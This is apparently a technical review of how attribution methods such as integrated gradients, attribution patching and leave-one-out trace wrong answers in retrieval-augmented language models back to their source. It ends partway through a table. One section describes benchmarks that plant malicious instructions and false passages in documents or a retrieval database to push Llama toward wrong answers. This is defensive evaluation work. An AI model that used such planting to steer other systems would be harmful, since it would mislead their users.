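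Guided-AP mainly improves the estimated size of effects, since both it and the comparison method found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. A shared adjustment can't correct one badly underestimated component, such as the saturated attention score in the bridge example. Correcting that estimate requires a true patch, which is run only if the component falls in the sample or its estimate ranks high enough.

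A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. On factual prompts, it reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. On name-swap prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, possibly because the calibration patches came disproportionately from prompts where a head's estimate was large. Where the correction helped, it would need an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration used. It is therefore better suited to studying a repeated type of failure than to diagnosing a single wrong answer.

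### When estimates and true effects disagree

Good agreement in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with true patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym or reversing a direction, and patched each layer's attention output. The target score was the error in the model's predicted movement.

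In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946. In π0.5, it was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Some of the estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign. When the instruction said "right" instead of "left", attribution patching estimated effects close to zero or slightly positive in four layers, while true patching found clearly negative ones. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which is still weak. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. Wulff and Cangelosi found the failure only because they also ran true patches, and it would be sensible to do the same on a few layers or tokens before relying on the estimates in a new model.

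### Gradients against learned masks

Another approach, *Matryoshka attribution*, uses gradients repeatedly to train a ranking of components. Each component's score starts at zero. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components near their original activations, and moves the others towards the partner's activations. It then adjusts the scores to help the model keep its original answer. Because k varies, training produces one ranking that works for both small and large sets of components.

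The method's first training gradient is the difference in activations times the gradient, as in attribution patching, but computed in a partly patched run. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores match a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training improves the ranking by testing many components together, which lets it account for interactions that a single gradient misses.

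On a benchmark that measures how well the top-ranked components preserve a model's preference for its original answer, the learned masks scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95. The researchers note that this measure gives most weight to large sets of components, so they added one that gives more weight to small sets. On that measure, learned masks beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and scored slightly lower for others. The learned ranking disagreed with the weaker gradient methods mainly about feed-forward layers, and much less about attention heads.

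A learned mask ranks components by importance but doesn't estimate how much the target score would change if one component changed. The researchers also trained each mask on a set of prompt pairs, for 5,000 steps in their extended tests. That is reasonable for studying how a model performs a whole task, but for one wrong answer with a handful of retrieved passages, ablation takes far fewer runs.

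## Tests against ablation and known sources

Researchers test attribution scores in two main ways. In a removal test, they delete or mask the highest-scoring text and measure how far the answer's probability falls. In a known-source test, they write prompts where they already know which text supplied the answer, then check whether the method finds it. The same scores can do well on one test and badly on the other.

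### Removing text and planting it

The comprehensiveness scores in earlier sections come from removal tests. Their counterpart, sufficiency, is the probability lost when only the highest-scoring text is kept, so lower is better. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses two related measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the k highest-scoring parts of the context are deleted. The linear datamodeling score is based on deleting random sets of parts. For each set, the scores of the remaining parts are added up as a prediction, and the linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities.

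The bridge example has four possible sets when the question is left in place. The target score can stand in for the probability here because the two rise and fall together.

| Removed | Actual target score | Prediction from gradient times input | Prediction from gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Passage A | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Passage B | −3.0 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

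Gradient times input ranks the four cases correctly, so its rank correlation is 1 even though two of its predictions are far off. The gradient norm can't represent a passage that lowers the score, and its correlation is 0.6. The top-1 drop is the same for both methods because both rank B first.

Removal tests can mislead because they produce unnatural inputs. A passage missing a fifth of its words resembles little in the training data, so the answer may change because the text is broken, not because the evidence is gone. How the text is removed can also favor one method, as it may have when Enguehard compared mask and padding baselines.

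Known-source tests avoid this problem by leaving the prompt intact, but the prompts are artificial. The answer is usually a short string that appears word for word in one passage. The label records only where that string came from, but other parts of the prompt can also shape the answer. If a method highlighted a word in the question that directed the model's attention to that passage, the test would count it as an error.

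### Four scenarios with a known source

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed known-source test of integrated gradients in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They first asked each model a question without any context to get its answer from memory, then supplied passages that gave a different answer. They counted a passage as the source if the model switched to that passage's answer, and memory as the source if the model kept its original answer.

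There were four scenarios:

- **Conflicting:** one passage contradicts the model's memory, for example by placing the headquarters of Newport County football club in Ankara.
- **Irrelevant:** one passage is about something else but contains a tempting wrong answer, such as a wrestling company based in Santiago.
- **Double-conflicting:** two passages contradict the model's memory and each other.
- **Mixed:** an irrelevant passage comes first and a conflicting one second.

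They also ran the two-passage scenarios with the order reversed. The questions came from World Capital, CounterFact, Fakepedia and ConflictQA. The models were GPT-2 XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models, all with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Sun and colleagues compared four methods. They ran integrated gradients on the logit of the answer's first token, with an all-padding baseline and ten steps. Feature ablation replaced one token at a time with padding and reran the model. The attention method used the weights of one head in the last layer. Their own method, MechLight, searches all layers for the head whose output most favors the model's answer over the competing one, and uses that head's attention weights as scores.

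They first tested whether the scores show if the model used the context at all. For each prompt, they took the five highest scores among the context tokens and measured how much these reduced the uncertainty about whether the answer came from context or memory. In the conflicting scenario, feature ablation typically removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty, MechLight 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention about 9% each. If the two sources were equally common, a 9% reduction would correspond to guessing the source correctly two times in three.

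These percentages are more reliable as a ranking than as exact amounts. The formula in the paper estimates uncertainty from the five prompts with the most similar scores. With so few neighbors, chance alone makes the labels look more predictable than they are. If the labels were evenly split and the scores were uninformative, the formula would still show an average reduction in uncertainty of about 17%. The 9% reported for integrated gradients is lower than that, so the software probably differed from the formula. A second measure, based on how well a small classifier learns to predict the source, gave similar trends.

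MechLight also has an advantage over the other methods because its choice of head depends on the label being predicted. It uses a head that promotes the passage's answer when the model gave that answer, and a head that promotes the remembered answer otherwise. Integrated gradients used neither this label nor a contrastive target.

### A good ranking and a poor signal

Integrated gradients did much better at finding the copied answer within the passage. In the conflicting scenario, its mean reciprocal rank had a median of 0.310 across models and datasets, close to MechLight's 0.345 and well above feature ablation's 0.175. With two conflicting passages, integrated gradients averaged 0.436 and MechLight averaged 0.526.

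Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. The reciprocal rank compares tokens within one prompt, and Sun and colleagues calculated it only for prompts where the model had used the context. Telling whether a model used the context or its memory requires comparing scores between prompts. Suppose the year in passage B always gets the highest score, with 30% of the total, whether the model copies it or ignores it. The reciprocal rank would be 1, but we could not tell from the score whether the model had copied the year.

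Scaling the scores may add to the problem. Sun and colleagues divided each prompt's scores by the sum of their absolute values, so a score of 3.0 out of a total of 10 and a score of 0.3 out of a total of 1 both become 0.3. This step would hide a tenfold difference in the context's effect between two prompts.

Sun and colleagues interpret the average reciprocal rank of 0.310 as showing that the answer token is often among the top three, but the average could also be about 0.31 if the token came first in 30% of prompts and far down the list in the rest. They examined 50 failures per dataset in which the model copied the answer but none of the top five tokens matched it. In the short contexts, the method highlighted punctuation or stock words such as "Fact:" in about a third of the failures. In ConflictQA, it highlighted names or descriptions near the answer in about half. In all four datasets,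 it also commonly highlighted words from the question, such as "Who".

Removal tests on the same data gave different results. This table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) in the conflicting scenario on Fakepedia. The values are too large to be plausible changes in the log-probability of a short answer, so only the comparison between methods is informative.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
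|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 843.7 | 815.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 834.6 | 811.1 |
| Attention | 849.1 | 614.1 |
| MechLight | 819.0 | 691.1 |

In the removal tests on Qwen, the four methods score within 4% of each other, and attention ranks first even though it is the worst at finding the answer token. On Pythia, integrated gradients clearly beats MechLight, so anyone relying on removal tests alone would have chosen integrated gradients over the method that won most of the known-source comparisons.

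### Length and position

All four methods got worse as the context grew. On ConflictQA they struggled to place the answer token even in the top ten. These contexts were not long by retrieval standards. Sun and colleagues list average lengths of 38 to 705 for single passages without giving a unit. Characters would fit the shortest examples, such as "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta", and would put the longest passages at roughly 120 words, about the size of one retrieved passage.

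With two of these longer passages, the methods also tended to highlight a passage in a particular position, even when the answer came from the other one. Integrated gradients and feature ablation favored the second passage, next to the question, while attention and MechLight favored the first. Reversing the passages did not remove the pattern, so it depended more on position than on content.

Sun and colleagues suggest two causes of the position bias. The models may rely more on text in certain positions, and the bias was strongest in the Pythia models. The methods may also introduce bias, since gradients depend on the baseline and attention weights don't always track influence. The models' reliance on certain positions can't fully explain the bias, because all the methods were applied to the same answers and erred in opposite directions. When integrated gradients attribute an answer to the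 last passage, an engineer should therefore check that the result isn't due to the passage's position in the prompt.

### Would another baseline or more steps help?

This test used a weak version of integrated gradients. It used ten steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and Sun and colleagues report no check of the completeness gap. Their baseline replaced the question as well as the passages, so the question received part of the credit, which is consistent with the failures where the method highlighted "Who" and "What". The single-logit target also gives credit to text that raises the logits of both competing answers.

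More steps alone would probably not change much. They barely improved comprehensiveness in Enguehard's tests, where the choice of baseline mattered more, although the gain could be larger when starting from only ten steps. However, the padding baseline can't be the only problem, because feature ablation used the same padding token and revealed more about the source. Ablation replaced one token at a time and left the rest of the prompt intact, whereas integrated gradients changed every token at once.

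A fairer version of integrated gradients would keep the question fixed, replace only the passages, use a contrastive target and skip the scaling. The sum of the scores would then show directly whether the context mattered. But two ordinary runs give the same number without gradients, so the best repair to integrated gradients amounts to an ablation for deciding between context and memory. Gradients would still be useful for dividing the total among the tokens.

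The results are therefore good evidence against a common default setting, but weaker evidence against integrated gradients in general. Sun and colleagues also overlook their own result on finding the answer token when they conclude that the method has "no value" for making context use transparent.

### Comparisons on longer contexts

Other studies compared gradient scores with rival methods on contexts more like those in a real retrieval system. *ContextCite* (2024) and *AttriBoT* (2024) judged scores by deleting parts of the context. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) planted malicious text and tested whether methods could locate it, and *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) repeated that test with more methods. Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD, their method of removing each sentence in turn, against sentences that a dataset marks as evidence. Xu, Gao and colleagues built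 prompts from correct, misleading and irrelevant passages for SCARLet, their system for training a retriever.

| Test | Reference | Average context | Unit scored | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Deleting top-ranked or random sets | Wikipedia articles, groups of documents, or news stories | Sentence | Top-k drop, linear datamodeling score |
| AttriBoT | Leave-one-out | 1,249 to 4,116 tokens | Sentence or paragraph | Mean average precision |
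| TracLLM, AttnTrace | Planted text | 10,614 to 18,409 words, or 50 retrieved passages | Passage | Precision and recall of the top five |
| ARC-JSD | Marked evidence | 100 to 1,754 words | Sentence | Accuracy of the top sentence |
| SCARLet | Passages of known type | Ten passages | Passage | Usefulness of the top passage |

Scores can't be compared across these metrics, so each comparison below is between methods in the same test.

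### Deletion as the reference

ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model with one weight per sentence, which serves as that sentence's attribution score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting pushes most weights to zero. As a result, 32 runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat the gradient norm, average attention and the other baselines throughout. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. One of the two measures, the linear datamodeling score, favors ContextCite because it measures how well a method predicts the effects of random deletions, which ContextCite learns from. That score also puts the gradient norm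 at a disadvantage, because the gradient norm has no sign. The other measure, the top-k drop, is more neutral, and the gradient norm did no better on it.

*AttriBoT* is a set of shortcuts for leave-one-out. The test identified the parts of the context with unusually large leave-one-out effects in a model of about 70 billion parameters, then checked how near the top each method ranked them. The shortcuts include:

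- **Reusing calculations.** Text before the deleted part is unchanged, so its stored keys and values remain valid. This saves about half the computation in theory and made the runs 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- **Deleting groups first.** The effect of deleting a paragraph was very close to the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences (correlation 0.97), so the method can skip the sentences in unimportant paragraphs.
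- **Using a smaller model.** Leave-one-out scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter one. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.94.

Together, these made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. For Llama, no baseline, including the gradient norm, gave a better combination of speed and accuracy on any of the three datasets. For Qwen, average attention was a surprisingly strong exception. An engineer who wants leave-one-out scores for a large model may therefore do better by ablating text in a small model than by taking a gradient through the large one. However, the small model may have made a different mistake, so the highest-scoring text needs checking in the model that gave the wrong answer.

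### Planted text as the reference

TracLLM's test had two parts, both using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the first, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer at five random places in a long document, then split the document into 100-word passages. In the second, they added five false passages per question to a database, from which the search system retrieved 50 passages. They used each method to pick the five passages it rated most responsible for the wrong answer. The gradient method summed the L1 norms of the gradients over each passage, as in the ContextCite baseline.

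The results below are from *AttnTrace*, whose version of this test includes the most methods. MuSiQue is one of the long-document datasets, and HotpotQA is one of the retrieval datasets.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue seconds | HotpotQA precision | HotpotQA seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
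| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

The gradient norm did about as well as chance on the long documents. A MuSiQue document splits into roughly 112 passages, of which about six contain planted text, so random picks would have a precision of about 0.05. On two of the three retrieval datasets, the gradient norm's precision was 0.11 and 0.13, where chance is about 0.10. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts, but the poor results with 50 short passages suggest that length isn't the only cause.

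Leave-one-out did badly because the planted instruction appeared five times, so deleting one copy left four in place. For this reason, *AttriBoT* recommends removing repeated text before using leave-one-out. Duplication may also have worsened the gradient norm's results, and repeating the test with a single planted instruction would show by how much.

The more successful methods deal with duplication in different ways:

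- **Each passage alone** gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the wrong answer, so the copies can't mask each other.
- **TracLLM** divides the context into groups, scores the groups in different combinations, keeps the best five, splits them in half and repeats until single passages remain.
- **AttnTrace** measures attention in random subsets of the passages. When several copies are present, they share the model's attention, but a small subset is less likely to contain more than one. It also averages only the most-attended tokens in each passage, which keeps a few decisive tokens from being diluted.

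Testing passages one at a time fails when two are needed together to produce the answer. In one experiment, one planted text said that Bob's favorite phrase was "No idea", and another told the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. Testing each text alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head by comparing the head's attention with the effects of deletions on training examples. After training, it needs only the attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that, in their own tests, it did about as well as methods that run many ablations per example. In the planted-text test, AT2 beat average attention on all three long-document datasets but did worse than average attention on all three retrieval datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the most useful heads differ between tasks.

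A high score on this test doesn't prove that a method follows the model's computation, because planted text can stand out for other reasons. The planted instruction contains both the question and the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also ranked MuSiQue passages by how similar they were in meaning to the model's output, without using the model's internal workings, and precision was 0.72, the same as ContextCite's.

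Combining ablation with a known source gives stronger evidence. When each MuSiQue document contained three planted instructions, the model gave the planted answer 77% of the time. After Wang and colleagues deleted the five passages that TracLLM had identified, this fell to 3%. The deletion therefore showed that the planted text caused the answer, as they had expected.

### Marked evidence as the reference

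ARC-JSD deletes one context sentence at a time and compares the model's predictions for each answer token with and without it. It measures the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each of the two probability distributions lies from their midpoint. The divergence can't exceed log 2 for any token, so one token can't dominate a long answer's score the way a huge change in log-probability could.

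Li and colleagues compared it with MIRAGE, ContextCite and a method that traces logits through the layers, using Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On average, it was more accurate than all three. ContextCite with 32 runs was less accurate but takes less computation when a context has more than 32 sentences.

The reference here is evidence that people marked as supporting the right answer, so the test measures whether a sentence supports the answer and only indirectly whether it caused the model to give that answer. If a model answers correctly from memory, a method that correctly gives the marked sentence no credit would count as wrong. Xu, Gao and colleagues' test has a similar limit because it judges which passage is most useful. In that test, removing random sets of passages did much better than averaging gradient times input.

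### Speed at long context

Gradient methods remain faster than leave-one-out as contexts grow. In the planted-text test, the gradient norm was about 17 times as fast as leave-one-out with 50 retrieved passages, 22 times on MuSiQue documents, and 43 times on NarrativeQA documents, which average 18,409 words.

Integrated gradients loses most of this advantage when the units are passages. If each step takes as long as one gradient, 22 steps on a MuSiQue document take as long as full leave-one-out, and the 300 steps that some prompts need would take about 44 minutes. For single tokens, integrated gradients still needs far fewer runs than leave-one-out.

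Testing each passage alone is a faster kind of ablation than leave-one-out. It took 4.2 seconds on MuSiQue, less than half the time of the gradient norm, because each run reads only 100 words and the question. An engineer can use it to find a single passage that is enough to cause an error.

### Which results depend on the reference

The gradient norm did poorly whichever reference was used. Deletion-based methods did at least as well when the reference was random deletion, leave-one-out or marked evidence, and TracLLM and ContextCite did far better on planted text. These references have different faults, so a shared fault is unlikely to explain the pattern. The tests cover gradient norms much better than signed scores. Of these tests, only Xu, Gao and colleagues' included gradient times input, and only Sun and colleagues' included integrated gradients. None of the main comparisons included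 attribution patching or attention times gradient.

Average attention's results vary too much to rank it reliably against other methods. In the same test, it did well on Llama 3 8B and poorly on Phi-3-mini. It was also fairly good at finding planted passages.

Leave-one-out's score depends almost entirely on the reference it is compared with. It scores perfectly by definition when the reference is also leave-one-out, but it is nearly useless for finding five copies of the same instruction. Its low score in the planted-text test is therefore no reason to avoid it when a single near-miss passage is the only source of the wrong answer.

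## Diagnosing wrong answers from retrieved text

If passage B has the highest attribution score, it is tempting to conclude that B made the model answer 1936. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The target score measures the error.
2. The baseline matches the alternative the engineer has in mind.
3. The first-order estimate is close to the effect of the full change.
4. The passage's effect can be read separately from those of the other passages.

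A passage's score can also be high relative to the other passages' scores even when the passage has little effect on the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* turns positive leave-one-out effects into shares of their total. With k passages, it labels a passage as a source if its share is at least 1/k. If three passages have effects of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the first gets 67% and counts as a source, although removing it would change almost nothing. For a diagnosis, a score is high if it is large enough to change the answer.

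### Does the target score measure the error?

An answer marked wrong may be acceptable. In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) gave an older question-answering model its retrieved passages one at a time and noted which ones turned a right answer into one marked wrong. They read 100 of these cases and found that 51 of the answers were acceptable, for example because they used a different spelling or gave a valid answer that the dataset didn't list.

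The error may also occur before the token being scored. Suppose the model reasons before answering and confuses the bridge with the tunnel in its second sentence. By the time it writes the year, much of the evidence for 1936 is in its own earlier words, so passage B may get a low score. The engineer should therefore score the first token that went wrong. They can check this choice by replacing that token with the correct one and letting the model continue. If the rest comes out right, the error depended on that token.

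### Does the baseline match the intended alternative?

If an engineer wants to know what would have happened had the search system not returned passage B, the relevant change is deleting B, not changing only its year. Suppose B in the bridge example had no year, so its value was 0, but it still received 60% of the attention. Replacing its content with other neutral content would have no effect, but deleting it would lower the target score from −1.2 to −3.0 because its share of the attention would return to passage A. To check the effect of the intended change, the engineer can write it down, make that edit to the real prompt and run the model.

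The alternative is harder to define when a system searches several times, because a change in one search can alter the later ones. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) corrupted a fact at a known step of a multi-step search, let the system continue, and tested whether diagnostic methods could find the step. On 51 failures that started at the second step, a method that repaired one step and kept the evidence from the others fixed found the right step 59% of the time. A language model that read the record of the search found it 49% of the time, which was not significantly different. Both methods had access to the correct answer.

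One method repairs a step and reruns everything that follows. It identified the faulty step only 14% of the time. The method tries the earliest step first, and rerunning from there probably also replaces the corrupted evidence at the second step, so the method blames the first. Choosing the alternative therefore includes deciding whether to hold later searches fixed.

### Is the estimate close to the full effect?

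Saturation and curvature can both make a first-order estimate badly wrong, and the reliability score detects some of these cases. But a good score applies only to the patch being estimated. For example, a patch that lowers the attention score of B's year to the filler's has a reliability score of 0.18, which passes because it is below the threshold of 0.3. The estimated effect of 3.01 is close to the patch's true effect of 2.8, but deleting B has an effect of 4.2.

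Making the intended change and rerunning the model shows whether the estimate was right. With only five passages, it makes sense to delete each one in turn, since a gradient might have missed an important passage.

### Can the effects be read separately?

In the bridge example, deleting B lowers the target score by 4.2 and deleting A raises it by 2.2. Adding these effects predicts a fall of 2.0 when both are deleted, but the actual fall is 1.2. Zhang and Wang call the missing part cross-terms. For changes δᵢ and δⱼ, the second-order cross-term is δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ measures how changing one component alters the slope for the other. Their correction omits these terms because it is designed for components patched one at a time. The number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure every pair grows with the square of the number of components.

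Repeated evidence is an extreme case, since deleting one copy may have almost no effect while another remains. Researchers can also filter it out of their data by keeping only clear-cut cases. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which studies long documents supplied as page images, examined a masking procedure that filters out ambiguous questions. The procedure kept 68% of questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy on the page. One check for repeated evidence is to remove, as a group, all passages that make the same claim.

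### Contrastive attribution on real failures

Tan and colleagues tested how well attribution explains failures on four standard benchmarks. They used AttnLRP with a contrastive target, the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better token. Qwen3-4B produced the GAIA2 failures, and Qwen3-0.6B produced the rest.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a clean pair of tokens | Average input tokens |
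|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

None of these benchmarks tests question answering from retrieved passages, but GAIA2 resembles it in length.

The researchers asked four language models to name the first token that made the answer go wrong, and people checked the result. On the three short benchmarks, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases. The paper's agreement table has no figure for GAIA2, where finding the first error is probably hardest. The better token had to correct the answer when it replaced the wrong one.

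Two researchers then judged whether the scores showed why each failure happened. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input scores alone were enough in most of the clean cases. When they weren't, the researchers looked at a graph of how relevance moved between positions and layers. In an appendix covering the three short benchmarks, input scores were enough for 34 of 57 cases.

The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant tokens. Too much weight on irrelevant tokens was also common, especially on EvalPlus and GAIA2, and the two often occurred in the same cases. In one coding failure, Qwen3-0.6B gave a large positive score to an irrelevant "(a" earlier in the prompt.

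These two patterns call for different repairs and different tests. Removing a near-miss passage should help if it has too much influence, but may only lead to another error if the passage with the right answer has too little. Deleting an underweighted token can confirm that it had little influence, but not that more influence would have fixed the answer. Testing that requires increasing the token's influence, for instance by repeating the instruction or moving the passage closer to the question.

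The labels are also partly a matter of judgement, because "too little" implies a standard for how much weight is right. The two researchers agreed on the pattern in 39% to 58% of cases before they discussed their definitions, and in 83% of 24 EvalPlus cases afterwards.

When asked for a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". Tan and colleagues classify this as underweighting because the word "commas" did not get a negative score, though it did in Qwen3-4B. But they also report that AttnLRP gave "commas" high importance. Both can be true if the word pushed the model towards writing a comma. Its influence would then be in the wrong direction, and repeating the instruction might make the error worse.

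### Masking the top tokens

Tan and colleagues also took 60 failures from all four benchmarks and masked the highest-scoring tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases where the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The "fix rate" in the last column counts a case as fixed if the model came to prefer any other token, even another wrong one. Tan and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so it is unclear how easily these predictions would have changed anyway. The comparison between methods is more informative, because all three were tested on the same failures and the plain gradient needed about twice as many tokens. In the comma example, the plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

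The failures that remained unexplained were mostly in mathematics. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which it gave as about 1.4, and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Neither the input scores nor the graphs could show how the model multiplied. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining the error would require tracing individual neurons. In another mathematics failure, most of the relevance went to the marker at the start of the text and very little to the reasoning. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for the wrong token, which no edit to a passage would remove.

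### What selecting clean cases does to the conclusions

The 17% for GAIA2 is about 51 of 300 failures. Tan and colleagues excluded failures mainly because they found no single token that would correct the answer, which was the case for 68% of failures. Another 12% were excluded because the model never stopped writing, and 5% because the researchers could not identify the first wrong token.

This selection favors near misses, in which the model goes wrong at one point and could have succeeded with one different token. It leaves out tasks beyond the model's ability and failures that build up over several steps. The finding that input scores explain most failures therefore applies only to the clean cases. Even if the scores had explained every clean GAIA2 case, they would have explained only about one failure in six.

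The masking results probably benefit from the selection too. Tan and colleagues looked for the better token first among the model's ten most likely choices, which favors cases where the model was already close to choosing it. Masking should move the model away from its error more easily in those cases.

Which better token is chosen seems to matter less. When three alternatives were tried for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. But this doesn't show what the scores would look like for failures that no single token can rescue. If no replacement token rescues the answer, a single-token target is probably unsuitable, and it is better to start by removing whole passages.

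The number of clean cases is also uncertain. The rates in the table imply about 145 clean cases for the three short benchmarks, but the appendix describes its 57 cases as the complete set.

### Features that predict errors

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several passages. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers kept 500 right and 500 wrong ones from each dataset.

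For each answer, they built an attribution graph whose arrows show the estimated contribution of one token's activations to another's. They first replaced the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are simpler substitutes trained to imitate them, and held the attention weights and normalisation fixed. This makes the calculation linear in the transcoders' activations, so first-order contributions add up exactly in the substitute model, though not necessarily in the original. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to a near-miss passage. They also traced contributions to a single logit rather than to the difference between two logits.

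The graphs of wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer links per token, and their influence was concentrated in fewer places. Qwen3 8B showed similar differences. A classifier trained on the graphs was 11.53% more accurate, on average, than asking the model whether its answer was right.

A feature can predict errors without causing them. For example, a difficult question might produce both a shallow graph and a wrong answer. The classifier would be equally useful for flagging answers to check whether or not the feature causes errors, but it can't show which passage to remove.

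Guo and colleagues came closer to a cause with an intervention on 667 MuSiQue questions, each supplied with both supporting and unhelpful passages. In wrong answers, the graphs had shown weaker links among the words of the question and stronger links from the question to answer words that matched the passages. They therefore made three changes to the attention weights while the model was answering:

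- In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5.
- In the early layers, they halved attention to the passages.
- In the later layers, they multiplied attention from the question to the generated answer by 1.5.

Taken literally, the last change would do nothing, because the question comes before the answer and can't attend to it. They may mean attention from the answer to the question.

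Together, the changes raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. Guo and colleagues compared the original model only with the version that had all three changes, so the result doesn't show which one helped or whether similar scaling elsewhere would have worked as well. It does support the claim that the balance of attention between question and passages affects accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the graphs, because the intervention changed attention, not path length or the number of links, and treated all passages alike.

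Attention can likewise predict an answer's source without causing the answer. Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in a text with something unusable, such as a dash, so that the model answered from memory. The attention head they normally used to locate the source still attended strongly to the replacement. Oh and Thorne studied 1,091 cases where an added passage had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The passage with the most attention was a helpful one in 41% of cases and the harmful one in 26%, yet the new answer came from the harmful passage in 68%. Their model read each passage separately before combining them, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. However, Tang and colleagues found that attention favored interfering facts when a newer model answered wrongly.

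### Why a citation is weak evidence of the cause

An engineer might hope to check which passage the model cited instead of running attribution. van Dort and Heuss studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct decides whether to add a citation, using simple factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They used true patching and strengthened or weakened components, but did not use gradients. Their target score was the logit of a citation's opening bracket minus the logit of a full stop.

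In choosing a citation, the model relied heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity, as with "Uganda" in the earlier example. The position where the model writes the answer was not among those that most affected the citation. A near-miss passage usually mentions the entity in the question, so it could be cited whether or not it supplied the answer.

Interventions confirmed that the identified components control citations. Multiplying by 1.2 the outputs of components that favor citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers. Multiplying by 0.6 the outputs of necessary components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

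The effects were much smaller in absolute terms on 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, which suggests that some of these components influence the answer too. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces the answer, so their study can't show how much answering and citing overlap. It explains why a citation appears, but a wrong answer with a citation still needs a separate test.

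### The bridge error, step by step

The procedure below, applied to the original bridge prompt, extends Zhang and Wang's "Screen–Flag–Fix" workflow by also editing the text itself. That workflow screens every component with an estimate that takes little compute, then corrects only the doubtful estimates.

The engineer first confirms that 1932 is right, then makes the model write "1932" and checks that the rest of the answer makes sense. The target score is the logit of "1936" minus the logit of "1932", which is 1.2. The engineer also records both logits.

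To screen the passages, the engineer runs one backward pass, which gives gradient times input for every token. As before, the scores are 2.4 for B's year and −1.2 for A's, so B is the suspected source of the error, and A seems to have counteracted it. In a real model, the engineer would sum each passage's positive and negative scores separately.

The engineer uses reliability scores to flag doubtful estimates. For the attention-score patches described above, the scores are 0.18 for B and 0.22 for A, so neither estimate needs correcting. A saturated head would give a much higher score, and the engineer would then use several steps or a true patch. The engineer also has to read the passages to flag any that repeat a claim.

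**Remove or replace the suspect.** Each row below is a new run of the model.

| Change to the prompt | Target score | Preferred year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1936 |
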